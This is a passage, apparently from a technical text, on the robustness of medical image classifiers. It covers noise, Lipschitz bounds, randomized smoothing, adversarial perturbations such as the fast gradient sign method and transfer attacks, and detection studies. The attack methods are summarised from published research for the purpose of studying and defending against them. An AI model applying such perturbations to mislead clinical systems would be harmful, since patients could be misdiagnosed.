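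The best counterexample comes from the same paper, in which Singla and colleagues built an artificial data set from waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. A shifted wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so shifts add no new directions to the data. On this data, the invariant network was two to three times as robust as a dense one. The dense network was more robust by the same factor when they used random patterns, whose shifted copies point in many new directions. Shift invariance therefore reduces robustness only for some data sets, depending on whether the shifted copies of one class come close to those of another.

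Results on non-adversarial disturbances are more favorable. Zhang tested ResNet50 on short clips in which noise, blur, brightness or viewing angle changes slightly from frame to frame. The five-pixel blur, though designed for shifts, reduced the share of consecutive frames with different predictions from 7.9% to 6.9%, making the network steadier under these other everyday changes too. Singla and colleagues suggest removing only invariances that a task does not need. Shift invariance is hard to give up when a mole can appear anywhere in the frame, so a developer who adds it should also test the finished network against adversarial perturbations.

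## How random noise passes through a network

Noise slightly changes almost every pixel of an image. These changes alter the feature maps in the network's first layer, and each later layer can amplify or weaken the effect. How much of it reaches the score depends on the network's weights and on the noise's pattern of increases and decreases across the pixels.

### Multiplying the layers' gains

Let L_k be the gain of layer k, the largest factor by which that layer can magnify a change. Noise η changes the first layer's output by at most L₁‖η‖ and the second layer's by at most L₂L₁‖η‖. For a network of K layers, the Lipschitz constant L therefore satisfies

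L ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K.

ReLU never moves two values further apart, so its gain is 1. The gain of a convolution or dense layer is the largest singular value of the matrix that describes it, which is quick to compute. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still gives the product of the layers' gains as the general upper bound on the gain of a network built from such layers.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, calculated that AlexNet's gains are at most 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three dense ones. Multiplying these gives a bound of about 790,000, even without AlexNet's normalization layers. Under this bound, noise of size 0.001 could change the list of class scores by as much as 790. Szegedy and colleagues point out that a small bound would prove a network is stable,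 but that instability can't be inferred from a large one.

The product of the layers' gains is usually far too large a bound because different layers magnify different patterns. Suppose the filter (1, 2, 1) is followed by the filter (−1, 2, −1) on a strip with its ends joined. Each has a gain of 4, so the bound for the pair is 16. The first filter reaches its gain only when all pixels change by the same amount, and the second only when the change alternates in sign from pixel to pixel. Each filter removes the pattern that the other magnifies most. The pattern that the pair magnifies most is the wave 1, 0, −1, 0, which each filter doubles, so the true gain is 4. With five such pairs in a row, the bound is about a million and the true gain is 1,024.

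The bound also treats every ReLU as if it passed on each change in full. When a ReLU's input is negative, it outputs zero before and after a small change, so the change disappears. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives this as a reason the product is overly conservative.

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured how loose the bound is. Computing L exactly is NP-hard, so they bounded it from above by the product of the gains and from below by the largest local gain over a sample of training images. The local gain is the factor by which the network magnifies a tiny change to an image. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude.

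The true value is probably much closer to the lower number. In a small example with two-dimensional inputs, the lower number was 136 and the upper one 389, and a search over a million points found a maximum of 144. For ResNet-18, Khromov and Singh looked for higher local gains by mixing the 1,000 training images that had the highest gains, but this raised the gains by less than a factor of two. Sampling cannot rule out a much larger gain at some untested image, but it is a better guide than the product.

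### Why training does not keep the gain small

Ordinary training increases the Lipschitz constant. In Khromov and Singh's experiments with simple dense networks, the lower bound on this constant grew 63-fold during training in a network with 256 units per layer and 40-fold in one with 65,536.

Part of the reason may be cross-entropy, the error measure that most classifiers minimise in training. It keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the correct class, and larger weights make the network more confident. Cross-entropy cannot be the whole explanation, because Khromov and Singh found similar growth with squared error. A classifier also has to give different answers to similar images from different classes, so its output must change steeply somewhere between them.

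In the two-dimensional example, the local gain was highest near the boundary between classes. If clinical models behave the same way, noise is especially likely to change the classification of patients close to the operating threshold. The mole that scored 0.52 has a margin of only 0.02, and its score may also be unusually sensitive to noise.

### Random noise and the worst direction

The Lipschitz constant describes the worst change of a given size, which random noise is very unlikely to produce. This is easiest to see for a linear score

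w·x = Σ w_i x_i,

which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Noise η changes the score by w·η. The change is largest when η is proportional to w, because every pixel then pushes the score in the same direction. In that case it equals ‖w‖‖η‖.

Now suppose the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, with a standard deviation of σ at each of n pixels. Its length is close to σ√n, but the standard deviation of w·η is only σ‖w‖, because most of the positive and negative contributions cancel. The ratio of the typical change to the worst one is

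σ‖w‖ / (σ√n · ‖w‖) = 1/√n.

A 224 × 224 grey image has 50,176 pixels, so random noise typically moves the score only 1/224 as far as the worst change of the same length.

Suppose a score measures average brightness, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 typically changes this score by 0.05/224, or about 0.0002. Brightening every pixel by 0.05 is a change of the same length, but it raises the score by 0.05.

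Correlated noise can do more harm. If all the pixels in each 8 × 8 block share the same random error, the image contains only 28 × 28 independent errors. Fewer errors cancel, so the average brightness typically changes by 0.05/28, eight times as much as when every pixel's error is independent. This matters for CT, where the noise in neighbouring pixels is usually correlated.

The gap between random and worst-case noise is also large for networks, even though they are not linear. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small dense network to read handwritten digits and searched for the smallest change that would make it misread each training image. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made it misread all of them. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of the images.

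### From the error rate to the nearest error

A network that rarely fails under random noise can still misclassify an image very close to the clean one. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) calculated how close in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They assume that the boundary of the set of misclassified images is flat near the clean image x, at a distance d from x.

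Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. For Gaussian noise, whose values follow the bell curve, this part has a standard deviation of σ, however many pixels the image has. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The error rate under noise is then

μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Suppose that noise with σ = 0.1 causes an error in 1% of cases. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 from the clean image. CIFAR-10 images have 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, so the typical length of the noise is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer to the clean image than a typical noisy copy is. For a 224 × 224 grey image, the typical noise length is 22.4, so the nearest error is almost 100 times closer.

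The formula also implies that the distance to the nearest error grows slowly as errors under noise become rarer. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, the distance grows only from 0.23 to 0.37.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error. For most images, its distance was close to the prediction. In one example, noise with σ = 0.08 caused an ImageNet network to misclassify a photograph of a panda as a "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. The search also found an error at only 0.024, where the network classified the image as an indri, a kind of lemur. If the boundary were flat there, 38% of the noisy copies would be classified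 as indris, so either this error was very common under noise or the boundary is curved.

A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, applies to error regions of any shape. If the error rate under noise is μ (and below 50%), at least half of the noisy images are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The median distance to an error equals this bound when the boundary is flat and cannot exceed it otherwise. The bound applies to distances from the noisy images, however, not from the clean one. Training against small adversarial perturbations can therefore make a network more resistant to them without making it better on noisy images. This happened with a digit classifier, an exception among the networks that Ford and colleagues studied.

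### Features with proven stability

Another approach is to choose the filters by hand so that the gain cannot exceed 1. Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, did this with the scattering transform, which has the layered structure of a convolutional network but no learned weights:

1. Convolve the image with wavelets, short wave patterns of several sizes and orientations.
2. Take the complex modulus (the strength of the wave) of each result.
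3. Average each map over a window to obtain the features.
4. Apply the wavelets again to the maps from step 2, to recover detail that the averaging removes, and repeat.

The wavelets and the averaging filter divide the image's squared size among them without increasing the total, and the modulus never moves two values further apart. The whole transform Φ_s therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1:

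‖Φ_s(x + η) − Φ_s(x)‖ ≤ ‖η‖.

As the averaging window grows, the features become invariant to shifts. Mallat also proves that they are stable under small deformations, such as the stretching of skin between two photographs. If a deformation moves the content at position u by τ(u), the change in the shift-invariant features is at most a constant times the size of the image times

max|∇τ| + max|Hτ|.

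The first term measures how much the displacement varies from place to place, and the second measures how abruptly that variation changes. A pure shift moves everything by the same amount, so both terms are zero.

Shift invariance alone does not make a representation stable to small changes in scale. Shifting an image does not change the strengths of the waves in its frequency spectrum, but enlarging it by 1% turns a pattern with 101 cycles per unit length into one with 100. If the spectrum sharply separates these two frequencies, it changes almost completely. Wavelets for fine detail each respond to a wide range of frequencies, so the same enlargement changes their responses only slightly.

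Wiatowski and Bölcskei (2015), in *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction*, extended the theory to many other filters, to ReLU and other non-linearities, and to pooling by averaging or subsampling, but not to max pooling. Let B be the largest factor by which a layer's filters together can multiply the squared size of their input, and let M and R be the gains of the non-linearity and the pooling step. If every layer satisfies

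max(B, B·M²·R²) ≤ 1,

the features change by no more than the size of the noise, as in Mallat's transform. Under a further mild condition on the filters that produce the features, a shift by t changes the features of layer n by at most

2πC|t|‖x‖ / (S₁ · S₂ · … · S_n),

where C is a constant and the S values are the pooling factors. With five layers that each pool by a factor of 2, the limit is 1/32 of what it would be without pooling.

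The theorem seems to contradict the finding that strides break invariance because it leaves out aliasing. It treats an image as a continuous surface and pooling as shrinking that surface. *Discrete Deep Feature Extraction* (Wiatowski, Tschannen and colleagues, 2016) derives separate bounds for signals on a grid.

The noise guarantee fails for freely learned filters because ordinary training does not keep B below 1. By Szegedy and colleagues' figures, even AlexNet's first layer can magnify a change 2.75 times, which corresponds to a B of about 7.6. Dividing the weights by a constant could meet the condition but would not make decisions more stable. If every score becomes 1,000 times smaller, so do the differences between scores, and the same noise still changes the decision. A useful guarantee needs a small gain and a large margin between scores. Wiatowski and Bölcskei's theorem covers only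 the features, and a classifier trained on them has its own gain.

Their deformation bound is also limited because it grows with the highest frequency in the image, which makes it almost uninformative for images with sharp edges, such as a bone X-ray. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Cartoon Functions* (2016) extends the theory to images made of smooth regions separated by sharp edges. Ramakrishnan and Varrier (2026) report in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Based on the Special Affine Fourier Transform* that later work found stability can fail when the deformation itself is too rough. They extend the theory to a wider family of transforms and test it on handwritten digits, which are very different from clinical scans.

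### Training on noisy images

For learned networks, most of the evidence comes from tests. The best-known test set is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, to ImageNet photographs at five strengths each. They found almost no improvement in relative robustness from AlexNet to ResNet. The newer networks were more accurate overall, but corruption increased their error rates by about as much.

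The obvious remedy is to add random noise to the training images, which is called noise augmentation. To see how far its benefits extend, Geirhos and colleagues trained a separate network on each of several distortions and tested it on the others (*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, 2018). Training on one distortion generally did not help with another.

Ford and colleagues got a more mixed result when they trained Inception v3, an ImageNet network, with Gaussian noise of varying strength. The table gives its accuracy on ImageNet-C, averaged over the five corruption strengths.

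| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Shot noise (as from counting photons) | 38.7% | 67.5% |
| Impulse noise (isolated wrong pixels) | 38.0% | 66.4% |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| JPEG compression | 56.2% | 63.6% |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Reduced contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

Here the benefit of training with added noise did carry over to other kinds of pixel noise, perhaps because all three kinds change each pixel independently. The benefit was small for defocus blur, and the network became worse at handling fog and low contrast. Training that only adds noise could therefore reduce accuracy at a hospital whose images vary in contrast as well as noise.

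Saving the noisy images as JPEG files removed most of the benefit of noise training. On the compressed version of the Gaussian noise test, accuracy was 36.6% with ordinary training and 40.3% with noise training. At the highest noise level, the noise-trained network classified 57% of the uncompressed images correctly but only 10% of the compressed ones, although people can hardly see the difference. Compression correlates the noise in neighbouring pixels, and the network had not trained on correlated noise. Developers should therefore add noise where it arises in the real imaging process and then apply the hospital's compression and resizing.

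Noise augmentation also leaves many errors when the test images have the same noise as the training images. After training on CIFAR-10 with noise of σ = 0.15, a network classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of new images with the same noise.

These networks are now old, but the 2026 tests by Saxena and colleagues show that altered images still cause errors in newer models. In *Multifaceted Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Novel Fourier Modules*, Grabinski (2025) reports that an architectural change, downsampling without aliasing, makes networks more robust even without adversarial training. This fits Zhang's finding that blurring before each stride also made predictions steadier under noise. Independent noise contains many short waves, which a stride aliases unless a blur weakens them first. Blurring with (1, 2, 1)/4 in both directions reduces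 the standard deviation of independent noise to 37.5% of its original value and leaves the brightness of a large uniform area unchanged.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses random noise to guarantee stability against any change to the image up to a limited size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier, g, from any classifier f. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, passes each copy through f, and returns the most frequent class.

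Let p_A be the probability that f returns the most frequent class for a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that no change smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer of g. For example, let σ be 0.25, and suppose that f chooses "benign" for 99% of the noisy copies and "suspicious" for 1%. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

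With two classes, this is Ford and colleagues' formula again, since an error rate of 1% means that p_A is 99%. The proof also relies on a flat boundary. Of all the classifiers that give class A with probability p_A, the one that a change δ harms most has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the probability of A after the change is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other classifier does at least as well. The proof makes no assumptions about the network's architecture or the gains of its layers, so the guarantee does not weaken with depth as the product bound does.

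Cohen and colleagues also mention a later result that applies directly to scores. If s is the average score over the noisy copies, Φ⁻¹(s) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. With σ = 0.25 and an operating threshold of 0.50, a mole with an average score of 0.52 is guaranteed to stay above the threshold only if the image changes by less than about 0.013. At an average score of 0.90, the limit is 0.32.

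These limits are small for a whole image. A radius of 0.58 covers a change of 0.58 to a single pixel of a 224 × 224 grey image, but only 0.0026 per pixel if every pixel changes equally, which is less than one of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file. Slight camera grain with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a length of about 2.2, well outside the guarantee. Such grain would still rarely change the answer, because it hardly ever points in the worst direction. Randomized smoothing therefore gives little direct information about how often ordinary noise will change a result. Shifting the image also usually changes it far more than the guarantee covers.

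Obtaining the guarantee lowers the network's accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained with noise. The table shows the smoothed network's accuracy on unchanged images and the share of images it classified correctly with a guarantee of at least the given radius.

| Noise level σ | Accuracy on unchanged images | Guaranteed radius | Correct with guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
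| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes several later studies that point to an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models. The loss of accuracy could be especially serious in mammography, where noise can hide the calcium specks that the network has to find.

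Calculating a radius is slow because the software has to estimate p_A from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds on one graphics processor and left at most a 0.1% chance of reporting a radius that was too large. Classifying an image without calculating a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the smoothed network gave no answer for 12% of the images because the vote was too close. This fell to 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. In a clinic, a close vote could be a reason to send the image to a doctor.

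The original network also has to work on very noisy images, which usually means training it on them. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes an alternative, denoised smoothing, that avoids training the classifier from scratch. A separate program cleans each noisy copy before it is passed to the existing classifier. A hospital could in principle add this program to a model it has already bought, but it would have to test the two together.

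## Worst-case perturbations and fragile features in medical images

Random noise seldom changes a network's prediction, because most of its effects on the score cancel out. An adversarial perturbation is a change of similar or smaller size whose effects add up. Anyone who knows a network's weights can calculate one, and on medical images a change too small to see can often reverse nearly every correct prediction. Researchers agree on this but disagree about why such changes exist and whether hospitals need to worry about them.

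### Calculating the worst small change

Write ℓ(f(x), y) for the error measure that training minimises, where x is the image and y its correct class. An adversarial perturbation δ solves a maximisation with a limit:

maximise ℓ(f(x + δ), y) subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε at every pixel i.

The limit ε keeps the change hard to see. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, ε = 1/255 lets each pixel change by at most one grey level in an 8-bit image. Szegedy and colleagues, who first demonstrated these perturbations in deep networks, looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class, rather than fixing ε in advance.

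For a linear score w·x, the solution needs no search. To raise the score as much as possible, add ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtract ε from every pixel with a negative one. The score then rises by

ε · Σ|w_i| = ε · m · n,

where n is the number of pixels and m the average size of the weights.

Suppose a model scores a 224 × 224 grey image using weights of size 0.001, and ε is 1/255, or one grey level. The worst-case perturbation then moves the score by 0.20, enough to lower a mole's score from 0.52 to 0.32. Random changes of the same size typically move the score only 1/224 as far, the ratio already calculated for random noise. If the weights keep their size, doubling the image's width and height doubles the effect of random changes and quadruples the effect of the worst ones.

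A network is not linear, but for small enough changes it behaves almost as if it were. The gradient of the error, which lists how strongly each pixel affects it, then takes the place of the weights:

δ = ε · sign(∇ℓ).

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which perturbs an image in a single step. Stronger methods take many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and keeping the total perturbation within a set limit.

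### What the first studies showed

Szegedy and colleagues found a barely visible perturbation that caused misclassification for every image they tried, in every network they studied. AlexNet classified all the altered photographs in one set as ostriches.

They also found that a perturbation calculated for one network often causes errors in another that has a different design or was trained on different images. Among six small digit classifiers, the share of altered digits that a second classifier misclassified ranged from 2% to 87%.

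Szegedy and colleagues described the misclassified images as lying in rare "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the linear calculation above is enough to explain the effect without such pockets. They tested a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when every pixel could change by a quarter of the brightness range, a change that leaves the digits readable.

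The one-step method evidently works even where its assumption of linearity fails, so its success does not prove the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the linear pieces of a network along the line between an image and its altered copy. The line crossed many pieces, and it tended to cross more in the directions chosen by the one-step method than in random directions.

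Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a remedy, adversarial training, which calculates new perturbations as the network learns and trains it to classify the altered images correctly. This reduced a digit network's error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or more, because such noise almost never changes an image in the direction that causes errors. Adversarial training also slightly lowered the error rate on unaltered digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%, but later work on harder images found that it raised this error rate.

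### Useful features that a tiny change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that worst-case perturbations exploit real patterns in the data. In their account, a network learns whatever predicts the label, including patterns that people cannot see and that a tiny change to the image can reverse.

Their definitions make this exact. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a feature g be any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

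E[y · g(x)] > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation of each image:

E[min over δ of y · g(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature is clearly useful by the first test, but the worst perturbations turn its average agreement with the label negative.

A feature can withstand random noise and still fail under blur or an adversarial perturbation. In an invented example, malignant moles come with a faint checkerboard pattern, in which neighbouring pixels are alternately 0.004 too bright and 0.004 too dark, and benign moles come with the same pattern reversed. A filter that matches the checkerboard and averages over a 224 × 224 image returns +0.004 or −0.004. Camera grain with a standard deviation of 0.05 shifts this average by only about 0.0002, so the pattern identifies the class almost perfectly. But an adversarial perturbation of 0.008 per pixel, about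 two grey levels, turns one pattern into the other, and blurring the image with (1, 2, 1)/4 erases the pattern.

To test whether real data contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only non-robust features matched the labels. They took ordinary photographs, picked a new class for each, perturbed the photograph until a trained network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. The photographs looked unchanged to people, so the labels looked wrong. They trained new networks on these sets and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a subset of ImageNet with broader classes.

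| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, each class always mapped to the same other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the stricter test because its fixed mapping makes the robust features point to the wrong class throughout training, so a network that relied on them would do badly on the real test images. With random classes, traces of robust features could leak into the perturbed images and help a little.

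The account also explains why perturbations made for one network can mislead another, since two networks trained on similar data should learn similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on perturbed images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones the ResNet-50's perturbations misled most often.

Not every adversarial perturbation fits this account, and Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that it does. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates perturbations that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues filtered the non-robust features out of a training set and obtained a fairly robust network from ordinary training. The 2026 paper qualifies this result, because under a larger perturbation limit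 of 8/255, only 2.0% of such a network's answers remained correct, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the non-robust features are, arguing that if they were as useful as visible ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

### The same test on medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. The tasks were tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays with and without pneumonia (PneumoniaMNIST), cross-sections of the retina (OctMNIST), organs on CT (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). For each task, they proceeded as follows:

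1. Train a network on the original images.
2. For each training image it classifies correctly, choose a class at random and perturb the image, by at most 4/255 per pixel, until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Label the perturbed image with the new class and train a second network on these images alone.
4. Test both networks on the original, unaltered test images.

All the networks had the same 16-layer design, similar to ResNet, and none started from pretrained weights, which could have introduced other features. Mouton and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, because some classes were much larger than others.

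The second networks did far better than chance on all five tasks. Balanced accuracy was 59% on PathMNIST, where chance is 11%, and 82% on PneumoniaMNIST, where chance is 50%. To a specialist, the second training set would have looked like ordinary scans with meaningless labels, yet the network learned enough from it to recognise pneumonia on real X-rays. Some leakage of robust features is possible because the new classes were random, and Mouton and colleagues do not report the stricter version with a fixed mapping, but leakage is unlikely to account for results this far above chance.

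They then used adversarial training to reduce the networks' reliance on non-robust features. Their version adds a penalty to the ordinary training error whenever the class probabilities for an image and its perturbed copy differ. They tested the networks on MedMNIST-C, a version of the test images with everyday corruptions such as noise, blur, changed contrast and JPEG compression. The table gives balanced accuracy for the two tasks with the largest gains.

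| Task and test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, clean | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| PathMNIST, corrupted | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST, clean | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| OctMNIST, corrupted | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Across the five tasks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by about 2 to 12 percentage points. On most tasks, it raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points. Under adversarial perturbations, the ordinary networks classified almost no images correctly, while the adversarially trained ones kept a balanced accuracy of 57% to 74%.

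PneumoniaMNIST was the exception. Adversarial training did not give the best results on its corrupted images, and the network trained only on non-robust features also performed well on them. That network scored 82% on clean images, close to the adversarially trained network's 84%. Ordinary damage does not necessarily destroy a feature that a calculated perturbation can reverse, as the checkerboard under camera grain illustrates.

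The images were 32 × 32 pixels, too small for a radiologist to read a chest X-ray, and all the results come from one convolutional design. The corruptions were artificial, and Mouton and colleagues averaged over them, so the figures do not show the separate effects of noise, blur and compression. Adversarial training took about ten times as much computation as ordinary training. They did not try adding the corruptions to the training images instead, which might have narrowed the gap with much less computation.

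The trade-off between robustness and accuracy is common but not inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple data set on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training finds one that is only accurate. In a test on CT images, described below, there was no measurable loss of accuracy. Where accuracy does fall, whether the loss is acceptable depends on the hospital. One with the same scanner and settings as the developer could lose correct diagnoses every day for protection it seldom needs, while one with older equipment could gain more than it loses.

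### Early medical studies

Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) extended the study of worst-case perturbations to clinical imaging in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. Their ResNet-50 models detected diabetic eye disease on retinal photographs, collapsed lungs on X-rays and melanoma on skin images, with AUROCs of 0.91, 0.94 and 0.86. Adding invisible perturbations calculated from the models' own weights reduced accuracy to 0% on all three tasks, and the models made these wrong predictions with almost 100% confidence.

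They also calculated perturbations using a separately trained model of the same design and applied them to the original model's inputs. The original model's accuracy was then 0.01% on retinal photographs, 15.1% on X-rays and 37.9% on skin images. Access to the weights therefore helps an attacker but isn't essential.

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, reported that medical models are easier to mislead than models for ordinary photographs. With ResNet-50 on the same three kinds of image, the stronger attacks pushed accuracy below 1% while changing each pixel by at most 1/255. They compared this with a limit of more than 8/255 for photographs. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the perturbations of photographs had to produce one particular wrong class out of many, while any wrong answer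 counted on the medical images.

Ma and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that biological textures may draw the network's attention to large areas unrelated to the diagnosis, so many more pixels can influence the score. The second, to which they give more weight, is that networks built for 1,000 classes of photographs are too complex for a two-class medical task, so their scores change very steeply around each image.

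The same perturbations were also easy to detect. Ma and colleagues trained simple detectors on the numbers the network computes just before its final layer, and the detectors separated altered from unaltered images with an AUROC above 0.98. On photographs, comparable detectors often score below 0.80 against some of these perturbation methods. Medical images normally activate only a small part of the network's feature maps, so activity elsewhere stands out. But these perturbations were not designed to avoid detection, and Ma and colleagues expect perturbations confined to the diseased area to be harder to find.

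### What an attacker has to know

The separately trained model that Finlayson and colleagues used for their attack had the same design and training data as the model it attacked, which favours the attacker. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, varied what the attacker knows. They tested two network designs on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and slides of lymph nodes, and calculated every perturbation on a substitute model. They limited changes to about 2.5 grey levels per pixel, which were at most faintly visible.

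Shuffling the values of each perturbation among the pixels served as a control, since it keeps the size of every change and destroys only the arrangement. For networks trained from scratch on retinal photographs, the AUROC was 0.86 on unchanged images and 0.85 with the shuffled perturbations, but it fell to 0.44 or 0.56 with the unshuffled ones, depending on the method. The drop therefore comes from how the changes are arranged, so a test with random noise cannot reveal this weakness.

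Many medical models start from weights trained on ImageNet, and the perturbations transferred much better when both models were pretrained this way. The table shows the attacked model's AUROC when both models were trained on the same medical images.

| Attacked and substitute model | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pretrained, no perturbation | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
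| Both pretrained, different designs | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Both from scratch, no perturbation | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both from scratch, same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both from scratch, different designs | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

An AUROC of 0.00 means that the model ranked every diseased eye below every healthy one. On the lymph node slides, pretraining neither improved the model nor helped the attacker.

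Perturbations made with a substitute model of the same design were much less effective when the substitute had been trained on different patients, even though both sets of patients came from the same collection. Models trained from scratch on small separate data sets were hardly affected. Bortsova and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely entirely on standard pretrained networks and public data, and not to publish every design detail. That advice conflicts with the openness that doctors and regulators need to judge a model. Finlayson and colleagues had expected most medical designs to become public because of that need.

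### Transfer, detection and a CT observer in 2026

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, used four medical data sets to compare how often perturbations made for one network misled another in the same family, for two families of networks. Perturbations made for one vision transformer misled another 91% to 93% of the time, averaged over perturbation limits from 2/255 to a clearly visible 32/255. Between convolutional networks, success depended more on which two were paired, and ResNet50 was the hardest to mislead, at 72% to 74%. The size and visibility of a perturbation hardly predicted its success.

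These figures are weak evidence about clinical models. The networks had ImageNet weights and no medical training, and Curl and colleagues counted every image misclassified after the perturbation, which may include images the networks would have got wrong anyway.

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a simpler detection method that adds a little random noise to an image and checks how much the score changes. The score of an unaltered image usually stays about the same, while an altered image tends to return to its original class because the noise disrupts the carefully arranged perturbation. Across three network designs and three kinds of image (chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs), the method detected 94.8% of altered images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of unaltered ones.

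The test conditions favoured the detector. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska discarded perturbations that did not change the class. For one model, when they kept all 624 images in the chest X-ray test set, detection fell to 86.1%. They also stopped enlarging each perturbation as soon as the class changed, which leaves the image just past the decision boundary, where a little noise can push it back. They did not test a perturbation designed to survive noise, although they consider one difficult to make.

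False alarms would be a bigger problem in a hospital. If 10 of 100,000 scans had been altered, the detector would find nine or ten of them and raise about 3,000 false alarms. Those alarms could still be useful, since they flag the unaltered images whose scores change most under slight noise, and a doctor may want to look at those patients again.

Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, used perturbations to test a model observer, with no attacker in mind. A model observer is a program that stands in for a human reader when physicists judge image quality. Theirs looks for faint cylinders, 3 to 7 millimetres wide, in CT images of a plastic test object and estimates how confident a person would be of seeing one. If it works, a hospital can use it to find the lowest radiation dose at which small, faint objects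 remain visible.

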